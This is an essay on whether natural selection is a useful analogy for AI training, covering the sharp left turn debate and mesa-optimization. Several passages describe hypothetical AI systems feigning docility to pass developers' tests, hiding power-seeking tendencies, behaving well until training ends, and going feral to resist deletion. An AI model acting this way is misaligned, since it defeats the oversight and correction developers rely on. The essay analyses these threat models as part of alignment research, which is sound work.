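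The biologist David Queller, another contributor to the symposium, argues that genes also form good Darwinian populations. To make them countable, he usually treats each variable letter of DNA as an individual that competes only with letters at the same position. But such a population can contain only four types, A, C, G and T. Godfrey-Smith points out that selection within it can change their proportions but not originate anything new. A gene for a useful protein needs the right letters at many positions, so its origin involves many of Queller's populations.

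### What the grade measures

Most of the five parameters in Godfrey-Smith's scheme correspond to something a search needs, although the scheme is not about optimization. Variation supplies the options, and S determines whether their success reflects how good they are or only luck. Fidelity of inheritance (H) preserves the good options for the next round, and smoothness makes it likely that better ones lie near them. So if selection is a search, it can be a good or a bad one, and whether it is an optimizer can be a matter of degree. H and S also matter to Flint's attractor definition, because a population with low values will often miss its target or drift away from it.

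But these parameters measure how much selection can build, not whether it improves anything. When organisms play the Prisoner's Dilemma, they inherit their strategies perfectly, compete intensely, and succeed or fail because of how they play. H, α and S are all high, yet mean fitness falls to its minimum. None of the parameters measures whether fitness depends on how common each type is, so a population can be close to the paradigm and still have no fixed objective.

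### Will selection make AI systems selfish?

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection will act on AI systems and make them selfish. Boudry and Friederich set out his argument in *The Selfish Machine* (2024) in order to criticise it. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet Lewontin's three conditions because there will be many of them, some will do better than others, and developers will keep and copy features of the successful ones. In nature, selection usually produces selfish organisms, and altruism evolves only under special conditions, such as kinship or repeated exchange, which Hendrycks thinks are unlikely to hold for AI systems far more capable than humans. He also argues that competition will push companies and governments to hand decisions to the most effective systems, which he expects to be deceptive and power-seeking.

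Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by refusing to breed from aggressive ones, or by killing them. In their view, Hendrycks uses a definition of natural selection broad enough to include breeding, but draws conclusions that follow only if selection is blind. They use Godfrey-Smith's framework to argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents take control of it. AI development also differs from paradigm cases of Darwinian selection because companies borrow ideas from each other, which tangles lineages, and because engineers can redesign a system from scratch instead of making small changes.

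They therefore compare AI systems to domesticated animals, whose reproduction humans control. When they were writing, people still decided which systems to develop and release, and GPT-5 did not emerge from competition in the wild among slightly different copies of GPT-4. They stress that domesticated systems could still be dangerous, since people have bred some dogs to fight and an army could select AI systems for lethality.

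Boudry and Friederich are right that Lewontin's conditions don't imply selfishness, but "less Darwinian" is a confusing way to express it. A breed of dog can score as high as wild wolves on all five of Godfrey-Smith's parameters. Puppies resemble their parents, the dogs vary, few of them breed, small changes in temperament make small differences to a dog's chance of breeding, and the breeder chooses dogs for their own traits. Boudry and Friederich add foresight as an extra dimension. But dogs are tamer than wolves because tameness helps a dog reproduce, and that would be true even if the selector had no foresight. For AI systems, the crucial question is which traits lead people to copy a system.

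Hendrycks replies that competition will reward dangerous traits. Boudry and Friederich respond that aviation and nuclear power are competitive industries that became safer because of regulation, liability and, for airlines, customers who cared about safety. They admit that AI is harder to regulate because it has so many uses and its inner workings are obscure. But they note that breeders managed for centuries without understanding genetics, although they sometimes produced harmful crops, such as new potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous.

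The comparison with breeders is less reassuring if an AI system understands how its developers choose between systems, because it could then pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes the system is already selfish, which is what the argument was supposed to show. They add that for the process to be Darwinian, selfishness would have to increase over many generations without the developers noticing and selecting against it, and they see no compelling reason to expect that.

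This is a fair answer to the claim that selection would create selfishness from nothing, but selection needs only a few selfish systems to start with. Suppose that 1% of systems have a hidden tendency to seek power, that it makes them slightly more effective, and that developers copy them 10% more often as a result. By the same arithmetic as for variant A, these systems would be in the majority after about 49 rounds of copying. Developers would have many chances to intervene, but only if their tests could detect the tendency. Tests that caught only the systems that showed it openly would favor systems that hid it.

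Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one scenario. If AI systems went "feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing power and money, selection would favour those best at spreading and resisting deletion. Even then, they think intelligent systems might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. Escape from human control would not be enough to start Darwinian evolution. Most computer viruses already copy themselves without permission, but they hardly evolve because their copies do not vary.

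## Evolution compared with gradient descent

Developers usually train AI models by gradient descent, which lowers a computed error called the loss, rather than by letting variants of a model compete for survival. Many arguments about AI risk nevertheless treat training as closely similar to natural selection, and in some simplified models the two processes do follow almost the same equation.

### Lande's equation

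In 1979 the biologist Russell Lande published an equation for how selection changes several traits at once. For one generation,

change in average traits = G × β

Here β lists, for each trait, how much the logarithm of mean fitness would rise per unit increase in that trait's average. G is a table of genetic variances, which measure how much heritable variation each trait has, and covariances, which measure how much traits vary together.

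The equation for gradient descent is

change in parameters = −(learning rate) × (slope of the loss)

where the learning rate is a number the developer chooses. The minus sign is there because training lowers the loss, while selection in Lande's model raises fitness. If all traits had the same variance and no two varied together, G would act like a single number too, and the population would climb straight up the slope of log mean fitness.

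Real traits often do vary together. Suppose that selection favours wolves with longer legs and lighter bodies, and that β is 1 for leg length and −0.5 for weight. (Selection is rarely this strong, but the numbers keep the arithmetic simple.) Each trait has a variance of 1, and the covariance is 0.9 because many of the genes that lengthen legs also add weight. Then

change in leg length = 1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = 0.55

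change in weight = 0.9 × 1 + 1 × (−0.5) = 0.40

The wolves get heavier, although selection favours lighter ones. Log mean fitness still rises by about 0.35, compared with 0.76 for a change of the same size straight up the slope, so the correlation slows the increase in fitness but doesn't reverse it. Weight can start to fall once legs are near their best length. If the covariance were 1, the correlation would be perfect and both traits would always change by the same amount. The wolves would then stop changing when the advantage of longer legs balanced the disadvantage of extra weight, even if a long-legged, light wolf would be much fitter.

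Unequal steps don't by themselves distinguish selection from machine learning, because Adam, a popular version of gradient descent, also adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. But developers choose Adam's rule, while G depends on the variation that a population happens to have and changes as selection uses up that variation.

The likeness also holds only if an organism's fitness doesn't depend on how common its type is, because otherwise β isn't the slope of log mean fitness. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, selection favours defectors at every step while mean fitness falls, so the population isn't climbing that slope.

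### Random mutations that average to gradient descent

Lande's equation describes a population, but a single neural network that mutates at random can also follow a slope. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) analysed a procedure that adds a small random number, with a standard deviation of σ, to every parameter of a network. The procedure keeps the mutated network if the loss does not rise. If the loss rises, it keeps the mutated network with probability e^(−b × increase), where a larger b makes the test stricter, and otherwise goes back to the old one.

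The procedure never calculates a slope. But for very small mutations, they proved that

average change in parameters = −(b × σ² / 2) × (slope of the loss)

which is gradient descent with a learning rate of bσ²/2. The reason is that about half of all small mutations lead uphill and half downhill. The procedure keeps all the downhill ones and rejects some of the uphill ones, and it rejects more of them where the slope is steeper.

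The equivalence holds only on average. For a network with one parameter, a slope of 2, b = 1 and σ = 0.1, the average change per step is about −0.01, but a typical single change is ten times larger and may go in either direction. After 100 steps on a constant slope, the network has moved downhill by about 1 on average, and individual runs still differ from this average by about 1. Whitelam and colleagues found in simulations that the correspondence also appears with mutations of realistic size, in both shallow and deep networks.

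If b is infinite, the procedure keeps only mutations that do not raise the loss. The average movement is still directly downhill, but its length is the same on steep and gentle slopes.

This result covers one network with one fixed loss, so it does not show that evolution in general is gradient descent. Whitelam and colleagues point out that it does not require a population, and that more elaborate evolutionary methods, such as those in which networks in a population communicate or change their structure, do not reduce to simple gradient descent. Natural populations are even more elaborate than these methods.

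The result also lets us estimate how inefficient random mutation is. With b infinite, a small mutation lowers the loss by about 0.4 × σ × slope on average. In a network with N parameters, the mutation is about σ√N long, and a gradient step of that length would lower the loss by σ√N × slope. The gradient step therefore lowers the loss by about 2.5√N times as much, or 79,000 times as much in a network with a billion parameters. Calculating the slope takes only a few times as much computation as calculating the loss, which is why developers rarely train large models by mutation.

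### Which differences matter

In the comments on *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes*, Steven Byrnes complained about "analogy-target policing", his term for the habit of listing differences between two things and concluding that nobody should compare them. He thinks a difference matters only if it undermines the point someone was using the comparison to make. For example, evolution began billions of years before machine learning and produced toenails, but no argument about AI depends on either fact.

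Training computes a loss, while nothing in nature computes fitness. This difference matters to the claim that developers won't get what they want from training, because a developer who notices bad behaviour can penalise it or change the loss. It is irrelevant to the claim that many small changes can build something complicated.

In a forum comment, the AI researcher Quintin Pope argued that "whitebox" optimization controls a system better than "blackbox" optimization, even if the person using it doesn't know how the system works. White-box methods calculate how each parameter affects the result, while black-box methods only try changes and measure the results. Yudkowsky, by contrast, expects gradient descent to be harder to align than natural selection because it is blunter, according to a summary of their disagreement posted with *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*.

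Whitelam and colleagues' result suggests that Pope's distinction between white-box and black-box methods matters less for this purpose than he thinks. On average, their black-box procedure moves a network in the same direction as gradient descent, but much more slowly. White-box methods are better at lowering the loss, but a developer can't use them to find out whether a low loss is what she wanted.

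A second difference is that selection acts on a population, while gradient descent usually adjusts one model. A population can keep two variants indefinitely or split into diverging types, and its members affect each other's fitness. A model with a fixed loss and fixed data has no rivals that could make its improvements useless. Biological examples such as rock-paper-scissors competition are therefore not a reliable guide to whether training will settle down, unless developers train several models against each other.

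The third difference is probably the most important. *Natural selection vs gradient descent* points out that selection shapes a brain's architecture, initial state and learning rules. Gradient descent is itself a learning rule. A wolf's genes help build a brain that can remember where the deer were, but they don't contain the memory.

Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, therefore prefers to compare the genome with the code for training a model. The table shows this comparison alongside the more common one.

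| In biology | Common comparison | Byrnes's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Researchers' search for good training settings |
| Genome | The model's parameters | The training code |
| Learning during a lifetime | What the model works out during a task | Gradient descent |
| Adult behaviour | The trained model's behaviour | The trained model's behaviour |

### The sharp left turn

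The choice between these comparisons is central to a dispute that began in 2022. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) predicted that AI systems will eventually perform very well in domains far beyond their training, including domains that would let them reshape the world as humans, unlike chimpanzees, have done. He called this a "sharp left turn" because he expected a system's capabilities to carry over to the new domains while its alignment (the match between what it tries to do and what its developers want) did not. In his next post, he added that the turn would probably break many of a system's existing alignment properties.

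His main analogy was human evolution. Selection never favoured skill at building rockets, but the brains it shaped for hunter-gatherer life eventually took people to the Moon. People's motives did not become correspondingly better aimed at leaving descendants.

Soares's colleague Yudkowsky offered a reason to expect the same of AI. In a passage that Byrnes quotes, he argues that reality "hits back" at false beliefs, because they lead to failed predictions. A system that learns to reason well about physics can also apply the same method to biology. Nothing similar corrects a goal that fitted the training cases but differs from the intended one elsewhere, because no experiment would show the system that its goal is wrong.

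OpenAI has reported, without appealing to evolution, that current algorithms generally improve easily measured capabilities faster than those that are hard to quantify objectively. Whether a system has good goals is also hard to measure, so this gives Yudkowsky's argument some support. But it's evidence for a gradual imbalance and doesn't imply a sudden turn.

### A billion inner steps for each outer step

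Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that humans had a sudden jump in capabilities for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. In most animals, nearly everything a generation learns is lost when it dies, and selection then makes one small change to the genes. Human culture passes some of the learning on, so later generations can start from what earlier ones found out.

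Pope estimates that one person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time that selection takes to make one, assuming two brain updates a second and a generation of 20 years. Even if only a ten-thousandth of what each generation learns entered the culture, culture would by this estimate advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

The estimate is rough because it treats a generation of selection as equivalent to no more than one brain update. But even if a generation were equivalent to 600 brain updates, culture would still be about 200 times as fast.

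On this account, human brains had been learning very fast all along, and then people found a way to keep some of what they learned. Pope thinks that AI developers have no similar gain available, because they put most of their computing power into training one large model instead of running millions of small training runs and deleting the results. Each new model starts from scratch, but it also uses much more computing power than the previous one, so reusing all the earlier computation would help far less than culture helped humans.

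He argues that to repeat the human jump by the same mechanism, developers would have to deliberately create an inner learner whose objective did not mention human values, give it about a billion times as much optimization power as the outer process, and let it run without supervision. He compares this to a car company that uses landmines as hubcaps. If its cars explode, other carmakers learn almost nothing about their own cars. Researchers have tried two-level training, but on a much smaller scale. One method used 10 to 40 times as much computing power in the inner loop as in the outer one, and later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner loop.

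Pope thinks AI could still progress rapidly if AI systems contributed to AI research or gathered their own training data. But he expects this progress to be less abrupt than the human jump and to leave more time for experiments.

One critic doubted his account of history because many animals already pass on information outside their genes, for example by teaching their young or changing their habitat. This ability is so useful that it has evolved in many forms, and it would be surprising if such a large advantage had gone unused until humans appeared.

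Byrnes has a different objection. He thinks progress requires producing ideas, selecting the good ones, and building on those, whereas Pope's account is mostly about passing ideas on. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, even without new data, because they can tell which of their ideas make sense. Humans have kept improving in this way for 100,000 years with basically the same brains, which suggests that the jump was more than a one-off release of stored-up learning.

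Byrnes therefore still expects a sharp left turn when AI systems combine all three ingredients without human help. He wrote in January 2025 that no publicly available model did this to any significant degree, but his statement is too old to be evidence about today's models.

He still agrees with Pope that natural selection is too different from AI training to support detailed predictions, so he instead imagines Ev, a demigod who designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to leave many descendants. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and drives such as hunger and fear of pain, tests them in Africa, and leaves. When she returns, she finds people playing video games and taking drugs to suppress the appetite she gave them. Ev is more like an AI developer than natural selection is, because she has intentions and makes design choices. The story shows how a designer could be surprised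 by what she designed, but because it is fiction, it isn't evidence of how often this happens.

### Is the human jump evidence?

Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objects that Pope's three conditions are much stricter than necessary. He argues that nobody has to create the inner learner deliberately, and that it only has to be better than the outer process at the relevant tasks, not a billion times more powerful. He also argues that supervision may fail. Natural selection still acts on human cultures, since a culture whose members have no children must recruit outsiders to survive, but this has not kept culture aimed at reproduction.

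He also thinks Pope's two routes to rapid progress resemble the human case more than Pope admits. For example, AI systems that help train other AI systems are rather like people who work out how to teach their children.

His most general argument is that the history we observe must make us more worried about a sharp left turn, because a different history would surely have made us less worried. In that different history, civilisation would have taken millions of years to develop through steady gains, and people would have consciously pursued genetic fitness.

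Pope replied that the human jump is evidence of a general tendency towards such jumps only if it would have been unlikely without that tendency. He thinks the jump was almost certain anyway, because learning was lost between generations.

Suppose we start out 20% confident that there is a general tendency, which would make a human jump certain. If a jump had only a 1% chance without the tendency, observing one should raise our confidence to 96%. If it had a 90% chance without the tendency, our confidence should rise only to 22%. In both cases, observing no jump would have reduced our confidence to zero.

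Human history is therefore some evidence, as Mowshowitz says, but it may be very little, as Pope says. How much depends on how completely Pope's mechanism explains the jump. The doubts about his historical account and Byrnes's example of the mathematicians are both reasons to put the chance that the mechanism explains the jump below 90%, but not anywhere near 1%.

### Reasoning models and selective breeding

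Since Pope wrote his essay, developers have started using reinforcement learning to train models to write long chains of reasoning before they answer. A reader suggested that this restores the two-level structure, because the model does a great deal of work between parameter updates. If each update used 1,000 chains of 10,000 words, the model would write 10 million words between updates.

Another reader pointed out that training can adjust a model according to the contents of its reasoning, while selection cannot write an animal's experiences into its genes. The reader added that when a chain of reasoning ends, the model keeps its parameters, including whatever they represent about human values.

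Reasoning models therefore reproduce only part of the structure that Pope described. They do a lot of inner work for each outer step, but training preserves some of it, so a culture would have less lost learning to recover. A group of AI systems that left notes for their successors would be a closer parallel to human culture, because their knowledge could grow without any change to their parameters.

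Yudkowsky and Soares made the comparison with evolution central to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which started a new round of argument. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* replies that training a model for a particular task is more like breeding animals than like natural selection. Another critic imagined breeding humans to be friendly and to accept correction. He expected this to work within the current range of human behaviour, and thought it might fail only at abilities far beyond ours.

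Breeding is the better comparison for judging how much control developers have, since breeders and developers both choose what to reward. But breeders also get traits they didn't select for. Someone who bred wolves only for longer legs would also get heavier wolves, because leg length and weight are correlated. Breeding also doesn't resolve the two-level problem, because a breeder changes an animal's genes and not what it has learned.

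*Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk*, an unfinished essay online by March 2025, argues that natural selection produced an inner optimizer because of specific properties that deep learning lacks. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, the pessimist Doomimir admits that the two processes differ but denies that the differences affect his conclusions. He uses human evolution because it's our only example of an outer optimization loop producing a general intelligence. That makes it worth studying, but a single case can't show how often such loops produce the same result.

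### The word "optimizer"

Byrnes's rule applies to definitions as well as predictions. Flint's attractor definition depends only on where a system goes, so it makes no difference that gradient descent calculates a slope and selection doesn't. The system must have a stable target. Selection with constant fitnesses has one, and so does training that converges on a fixed loss. Rock-paper-scissors selection may not have one, and the same is true of a pair of models that cycle in response to each other. The definition therefore groups some cases of selection with some cases of training instead of separating the two processes.

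The search-based definition separates gradient descent from evolution, since the loss is written down and fitness isn't. This matters if we want to know whether someone could redirect the process by editing its objective, as a developer can. But the difference can't refute an argument that needs only a process that keeps favouring some outcomes over others. Fowler accepted this in the exchange with Byrnes, and said that the listed differences couldn't be used to argue against the sharp left turn.

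The dispute between Soares and Pope would not change much if everyone agreed on a definition of optimization. Pope already describes evolution as an outer optimizer, but he disagrees with Soares about how it was connected to the brains it produced and whether AI developers are building anything similar.

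## What the verdict means for mesa-optimization

Soares uses human evolution to predict that AI systems' abilities will suddenly outrun their alignment. A more modest argument from the same example is that training can produce a system whose goals differ from what the training rewards. Hubinger and colleagues supplied the vocabulary for this argument. A base optimizer, such as gradient descent, searches for an algorithm that does well at some task. If that algorithm is itself an optimizer, they call it a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta").

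A base optimizer uses its base objective to choose between algorithms, and a mesa-optimizer uses its mesa-objective to choose between its own outputs. Programmers write only the base objective. In Hubinger's maze example, a system that learned to head for the green arrow does as well as one that heads for the exit, until someone moves the arrow. Hubinger and colleagues call such a system pseudo-aligned. They use "the inner alignment problem" for the task of making the two objectives match.

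The argument from evolution is usually something like this:

1. Evolution optimised humans for inclusive fitness.
2. Humans are optimizers, but they pursue other things, such as good food and sex without children.
3. Therefore, a process that optimises for one thing can produce an optimizer that pursues another.

Some people go further and conclude that AI training probably will do this. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* describes one version of this argument, in which people's failure to pursue inclusive fitness shows that alignment doesn't happen by default.

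### From taste buds to the 2025 book

The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides wrote that individual organisms are best thought of as "adaptation-executers" rather than fitness-maximizers. Yudkowsky took up the phrase in 2007 in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*. Human taste buds evolved when calories were scarce, and they still make people want sugar and fat, although chocolate is now cheap and overeating is a bigger danger than starvation in rich countries.

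Yudkowsky compared the taste bud to a screwdriver, which doesn't reshape itself when someone tries it on the wrong kind of screw. The designer had a purpose in mind, but the tool itself has only a shape. Taste buds exist because generations of ancestors who liked sugar ate fruit and had children, but nothing in a taste bud refers to children. *Thou Art Godshatter* adds that nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century, and that our brains make sex pleasurable whether or not it can lead to reproduction.

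In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues applied the idea to machine learning. They described plants as following rules that selection has tuned, whereas human brains also search for ways to achieve goals. This search lets people do things that are new in evolutionary terms, such as building computers, but also things that reduce their fitness, such as deciding not to have children.

In a popular account, *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a robot that learns to put strawberries in a metal bucket on sunny days. It may actually have learned to throw them at the brightest thing around, in which case it will throw them at a streetlight after dark. Developers could notice and correct this. But if the robot were a mesa-optimizer that understood its situation, it might use the bucket until training ended, because throwing strawberries at the streetlight would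 lead the developers to change its goal.

Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses the comparison to support a much larger claim, that people will lose control of superhuman AI by default (AI Frontiers, *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, 2025). One of the book's main premises, as Hanson (2025) paraphrases it in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, is that knowing natural selection or training produced a mind tells us little about what it will want in other conditions. The book's online supplement, *Human Values Are Contingent*, applies this to kindness. It suggests that our ancestors needed to predict each other's behaviour and used their own brains as a model, which is why we wince when someone else drops a rock on their toe. If so, kindness depended on details of our history that AI training need not share.

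### Was there an objective for humans to miss?

The first premise is false by Hubinger and colleagues' own definition, because nothing in nature explicitly represents inclusive fitness. Under Byrnes's weaker condition, the premise would be true only if we could deduce, from how selection acted on our ancestors, that selection kept raising their inclusive fitness. That would be hard to show, since much of an ancestor's success depended on what other people did.

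We can restate the argument without giving selection an objective. Desires for sugar, sex and the company of children spread among our ancestors because people who had them left more surviving descendants. People still act on these desires in new conditions, where doing so often leaves them with fewer descendants than they could have had. Similarly, AI training keeps whatever internal structure lowers the loss on the training data, and that structure may produce quite different results elsewhere.

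This version describes only what spread, why it spread and what it leads to now. It doesn't imply that anything went wrong from evolution's point of view, since evolution has no point of view. The word "misaligned" fits AI systems better, because their developers had goals for them.

One critic of the original argument thinks that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and is not what selection aims at. He imagines someone breeding peppered moths to be pale. Of 100 moths, 36 have two copies of a pale gene version, 48 have one and 16 have none. The breeder uses all of the first group, three quarters of the second and half of the third. The breeding moths carry 108 of the original 120 pale copies (90%) and 52 of the 80 dark ones (65%), so the pale version's share rises from 60% to 67.5%. The 90% and 65% are the fitnesses of the two versions, and they show how strongly the breeder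 favours paleness. But it would be odd to say the breeder was breeding for fitness, because whatever trait he chose would have had the highest fitness by definition.

The critic argues that the traits natural selection favours also change over time. It favoured pale moths, then dark ones when soot covered the trees, then pale ones again. By contrast, someone who trains an AI system to recognise pictures rewards the same thing throughout, so the critic would expect the system to end up closer to what its training rewarded than humans are to maximising fitness.

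A reader replied that cause and effect run in opposite directions in the two cases. The breeder's choice of colour determines which moths reproduce, whereas in the wild the colour results from which moths reproduce, and that depends on birds and bark. Reproduction therefore explains why selection favoured dark moths in one century and pale ones in the next, while neither colour explains the other. The reader also pointed out that some AI training, like AlphaZero's, rewards different tactics at different times.

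The reply is right about wild moths, but it only restores reproduction as a standard for comparing rivals and doesn't make fitness a fixed quantity that selection always increases. The restated argument doesn't depend on who is right, since both sides accept that a desire can outlast the conditions that made it useful. The critic agreed with this in his answer and objected only to the further claim that we should expect behaviour to diverge drastically.

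### What people want, and how many children they have

The usual evidence for the second premise is contraception. At 2024 birth rates, the average woman worldwide would have about 2.25 children, according to the United Nations. In South Korea the figure was about 0.75, a rate that would make each generation little more than a third as large as the one before.

These averages are weaker evidence than they look. Fitness is relative, so a low national average doesn't show that any particular person is failing to maximise their fitness. A couple with two well-fed children may have more grandchildren than a couple with six hungry ones. Many people who could afford to raise more children choose not to, which is stronger evidence. Men could also leave far more descendants by donating to as many sperm banks as possible, and hardly any try. Alexander says he wants children because he likes them,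 but doesn't want to donate to hundreds of sperm banks.

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares proposes a harsher test. He asks whether you would agree to be killed and replaced by something that used your atoms to spread your genes as effectively as possible. A true fitness-maximizer would think this a wonderful offer. Soares would refuse it, though he would gladly be replaced by something that pursued his own ideal values.

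People also limited how many children they had long before modern contraception. Anthropologists who worked among the Ayoreo, a foraging people in Bolivia, reported in the 1980s that 54 of 141 births had ended in infanticide. Foragers who move often can carry only a few small children, while farmers can put children to work and tend to have more. The critic who described the moth breeder infers that people have always weighed children against other desires. He thinks modern families are small because people are making the same trade-off in richer conditions, not because they suddenly broke with what selection favoured.

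This rightly corrects the story in which people wanted only sex until the pill separated it from reproduction, but it also fits the restated argument. If people's desires and the way they weigh them have hardly changed, then changed conditions must explain why those desires now lead to fewer children. The same desires can also lead to new behaviour. People have always feared disease and wanted to protect each other, but this didn't lead them to eradicate smallpox until the twentieth century.

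A reader of Yudkowsky's post defended the older view that organisms maximise their expected fitness. He thought calling them adaptation-executers was like saying that a chess computer merely executes instructions, when executing instructions is how it tries to win. On his view, organisms in strange surroundings still maximise expected fitness but have mistaken expectations. Other readers answered that people don't calculate their fitness the way a chess computer calculates how good its position is. They added that the theory no longer predicts anything if it can explain even a childless person's suicide as an attempt to maximise expected fitness.

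*Thou Art Godshatter* and Alexander both suggest that one reason selection didn't give people the goal of spreading their genes is that our ancestors had no concept of a gene. This is probably not the whole explanation, because our ancestors did understand grandchildren, and wanting as many as possible would have been a much better guide to fitness than the mixture of curiosity, comfort and status that people care about. So it is probably less reassuring than it might seem that an AI model trained on human writing has some concept of what its developers want.

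### Does the size of the population show success?

Another critic thinks human evolution is an example of alignment going well. There are now more than eight billion people, compared with at most a few million before farming. He argues that we should judge success by the species, because selection works through trial and error across many imperfect individuals and so couldn't have made all of them perfectly aligned. If brains had usually escaped evolution's control, we might have found the remains of earlier species that became intelligent and stopped reproducing. Instead, many people throughout history, such as a Sumerian who lived for the success of his children and kin, have openly wanted what selection favoured.

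The size of the human population refutes the idea that human desires quickly became useless for reproduction, but it isn't a good measure of what selection favours. A gene spreads by doing better than its rivals, even if this makes the whole population smaller, as the Prisoner's Dilemma shows. In addition, most of the population growth came from farming and medicine, which spread much faster than genes could change.

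The critic's main opponent made a different point, that our history fits many possible objectives. People have multiplied copies of their genes as DNA, which fits both the objective of copying genes as DNA and the objective of copying them as "DNA or any format that works the same way". If people ever replaced their bodies with computer simulations, that would be a total failure by the first objective and a triumph by the second. We can't use past success to decide which objective to use, just as we can't learn whether a system wants exits or arrows from mazes that have an arrow at every exit.

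He concluded that evolution is useful mainly for rebutting the claim that a system trained on rewards could never end up with the wrong goal. One clear counterexample is enough to refute that claim, and a person who knowingly acts against their own reproduction is one. He thinks evolution differs too much from AI training to support anything stronger. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* reaches nearly the same verdict. It accepts that a selection process can produce something whose goals don't perfectly match the process's criterion, but denies that evolution shows much more.

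### Are humans mesa-optimizers?

Even the weak conclusion requires humans to be optimizers. People search through options when they plan a journey or decide what to cook. But the search-based definition also requires an explicit objective inside the system, and nobody has found a part of the brain that stores one objective for the rest to maximise. A strict reading of the definition may therefore exclude both evolution and humans, which would leave the "existence proof" without a base optimizer or a mesa-optimizer.

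One response is to stop requiring an optimizer. A small neural network may learn to go to the nearest key when it was meant to learn to open chests. It does no explicit search, but it competently pursues the wrong thing in new surroundings. One writer therefore recommended replacing "mesa-optimizers" with "malign generalization", meaning that a system's abilities carry over to new situations while the intended objective doesn't. This term can be applied to people without a theory of how their brains work, and it includes trained models that Hubinger and colleagues' term "mesa-optimizer" would exclude.

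Hubinger and colleagues also use a broader term, the behavioural objective, for whatever a system's behaviour appears to optimise. Because even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, the term is too broad to save the argument by itself.

Kenton and colleagues' causal test is more useful here, although they did not apply it to this case. The pill changed the effect of sex on the number of births. If people sought only births from sex, they would have had no reason to take the pill and would have lost interest in sex while using it. Instead, millions of people adopted it to have sex without having children, and many stop taking it when they want a child. By this test, people are agents who seek sex and children separately. A population under selection can also pass the test, with offspring as its utility. People's goals therefore differ from the population's, as the argument about mesa-optimization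 requires.

This preserves the weak conclusion, but the test ignores whether a system searches internally. Hubinger and colleagues cared about search because they expected it to make a system competent in situations its training had never covered.

They offer a simple model of when training would favour such a system. Suppose the base optimizer can supply P bits of optimization in total and must prepare for N situations that each need a different response. It can also spend f(x) of those bits on building a learned algorithm that supplies x bits itself in whatever situation it meets. Each situation then receives

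(P − f(x)) / N + x

If P is 1,000 bits and f(x) is x², preparing in advance for two situations gives 500 bits for each, and the best learned optimizer raises this to 500.5. With 40 situations, advance preparation gives 25 bits each. A learned optimizer that supplies 20 bits uses 400 of the 1,000, and the remaining 600 add 15 per situation, for a total of 35 each. More varied surroundings therefore favour mesa-optimizers, which may be why animals with brains evolved flexible behaviour and plants did not. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes many questionable assumptions.

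They also give a reason why evolution may have favoured mesa-optimizers more than deep learning does. Selection acts on DNA, which is far too short to specify every connection in a brain, so selection had to favour compact designs, such as a general method of search. Gradient descent doesn't have this constraint because it sets each parameter of a network directly. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* uses the same difference to question how much we can learn about AI from human desires. It might be impossible to build a genome that made every adult want only to spread their genes, whatever their upbringing. If so, selection's failure to find one is weak evidence that developers can't give a goal to a network whose parameters they adjust directly.

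### Evidence from trained models

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares continued reliance on evolution to estimating the casualties of the war in Ukraine from the average of past wars, when direct estimates exist. Researchers can now train a model, put it in new situations and see what it does. In 2025, for example, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write code with hidden security flaws, and it then also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. This is much better evidence than human evolution about how training generalises, because it involves the kind of system and training in question. The analogy is no longer needed to show that training can have unwanted effects in new situations. But neither the experiment nor evolution shows whether the model was searching for ways to achieve a mesa-objective, or how a system far more capable than humans would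 behave.
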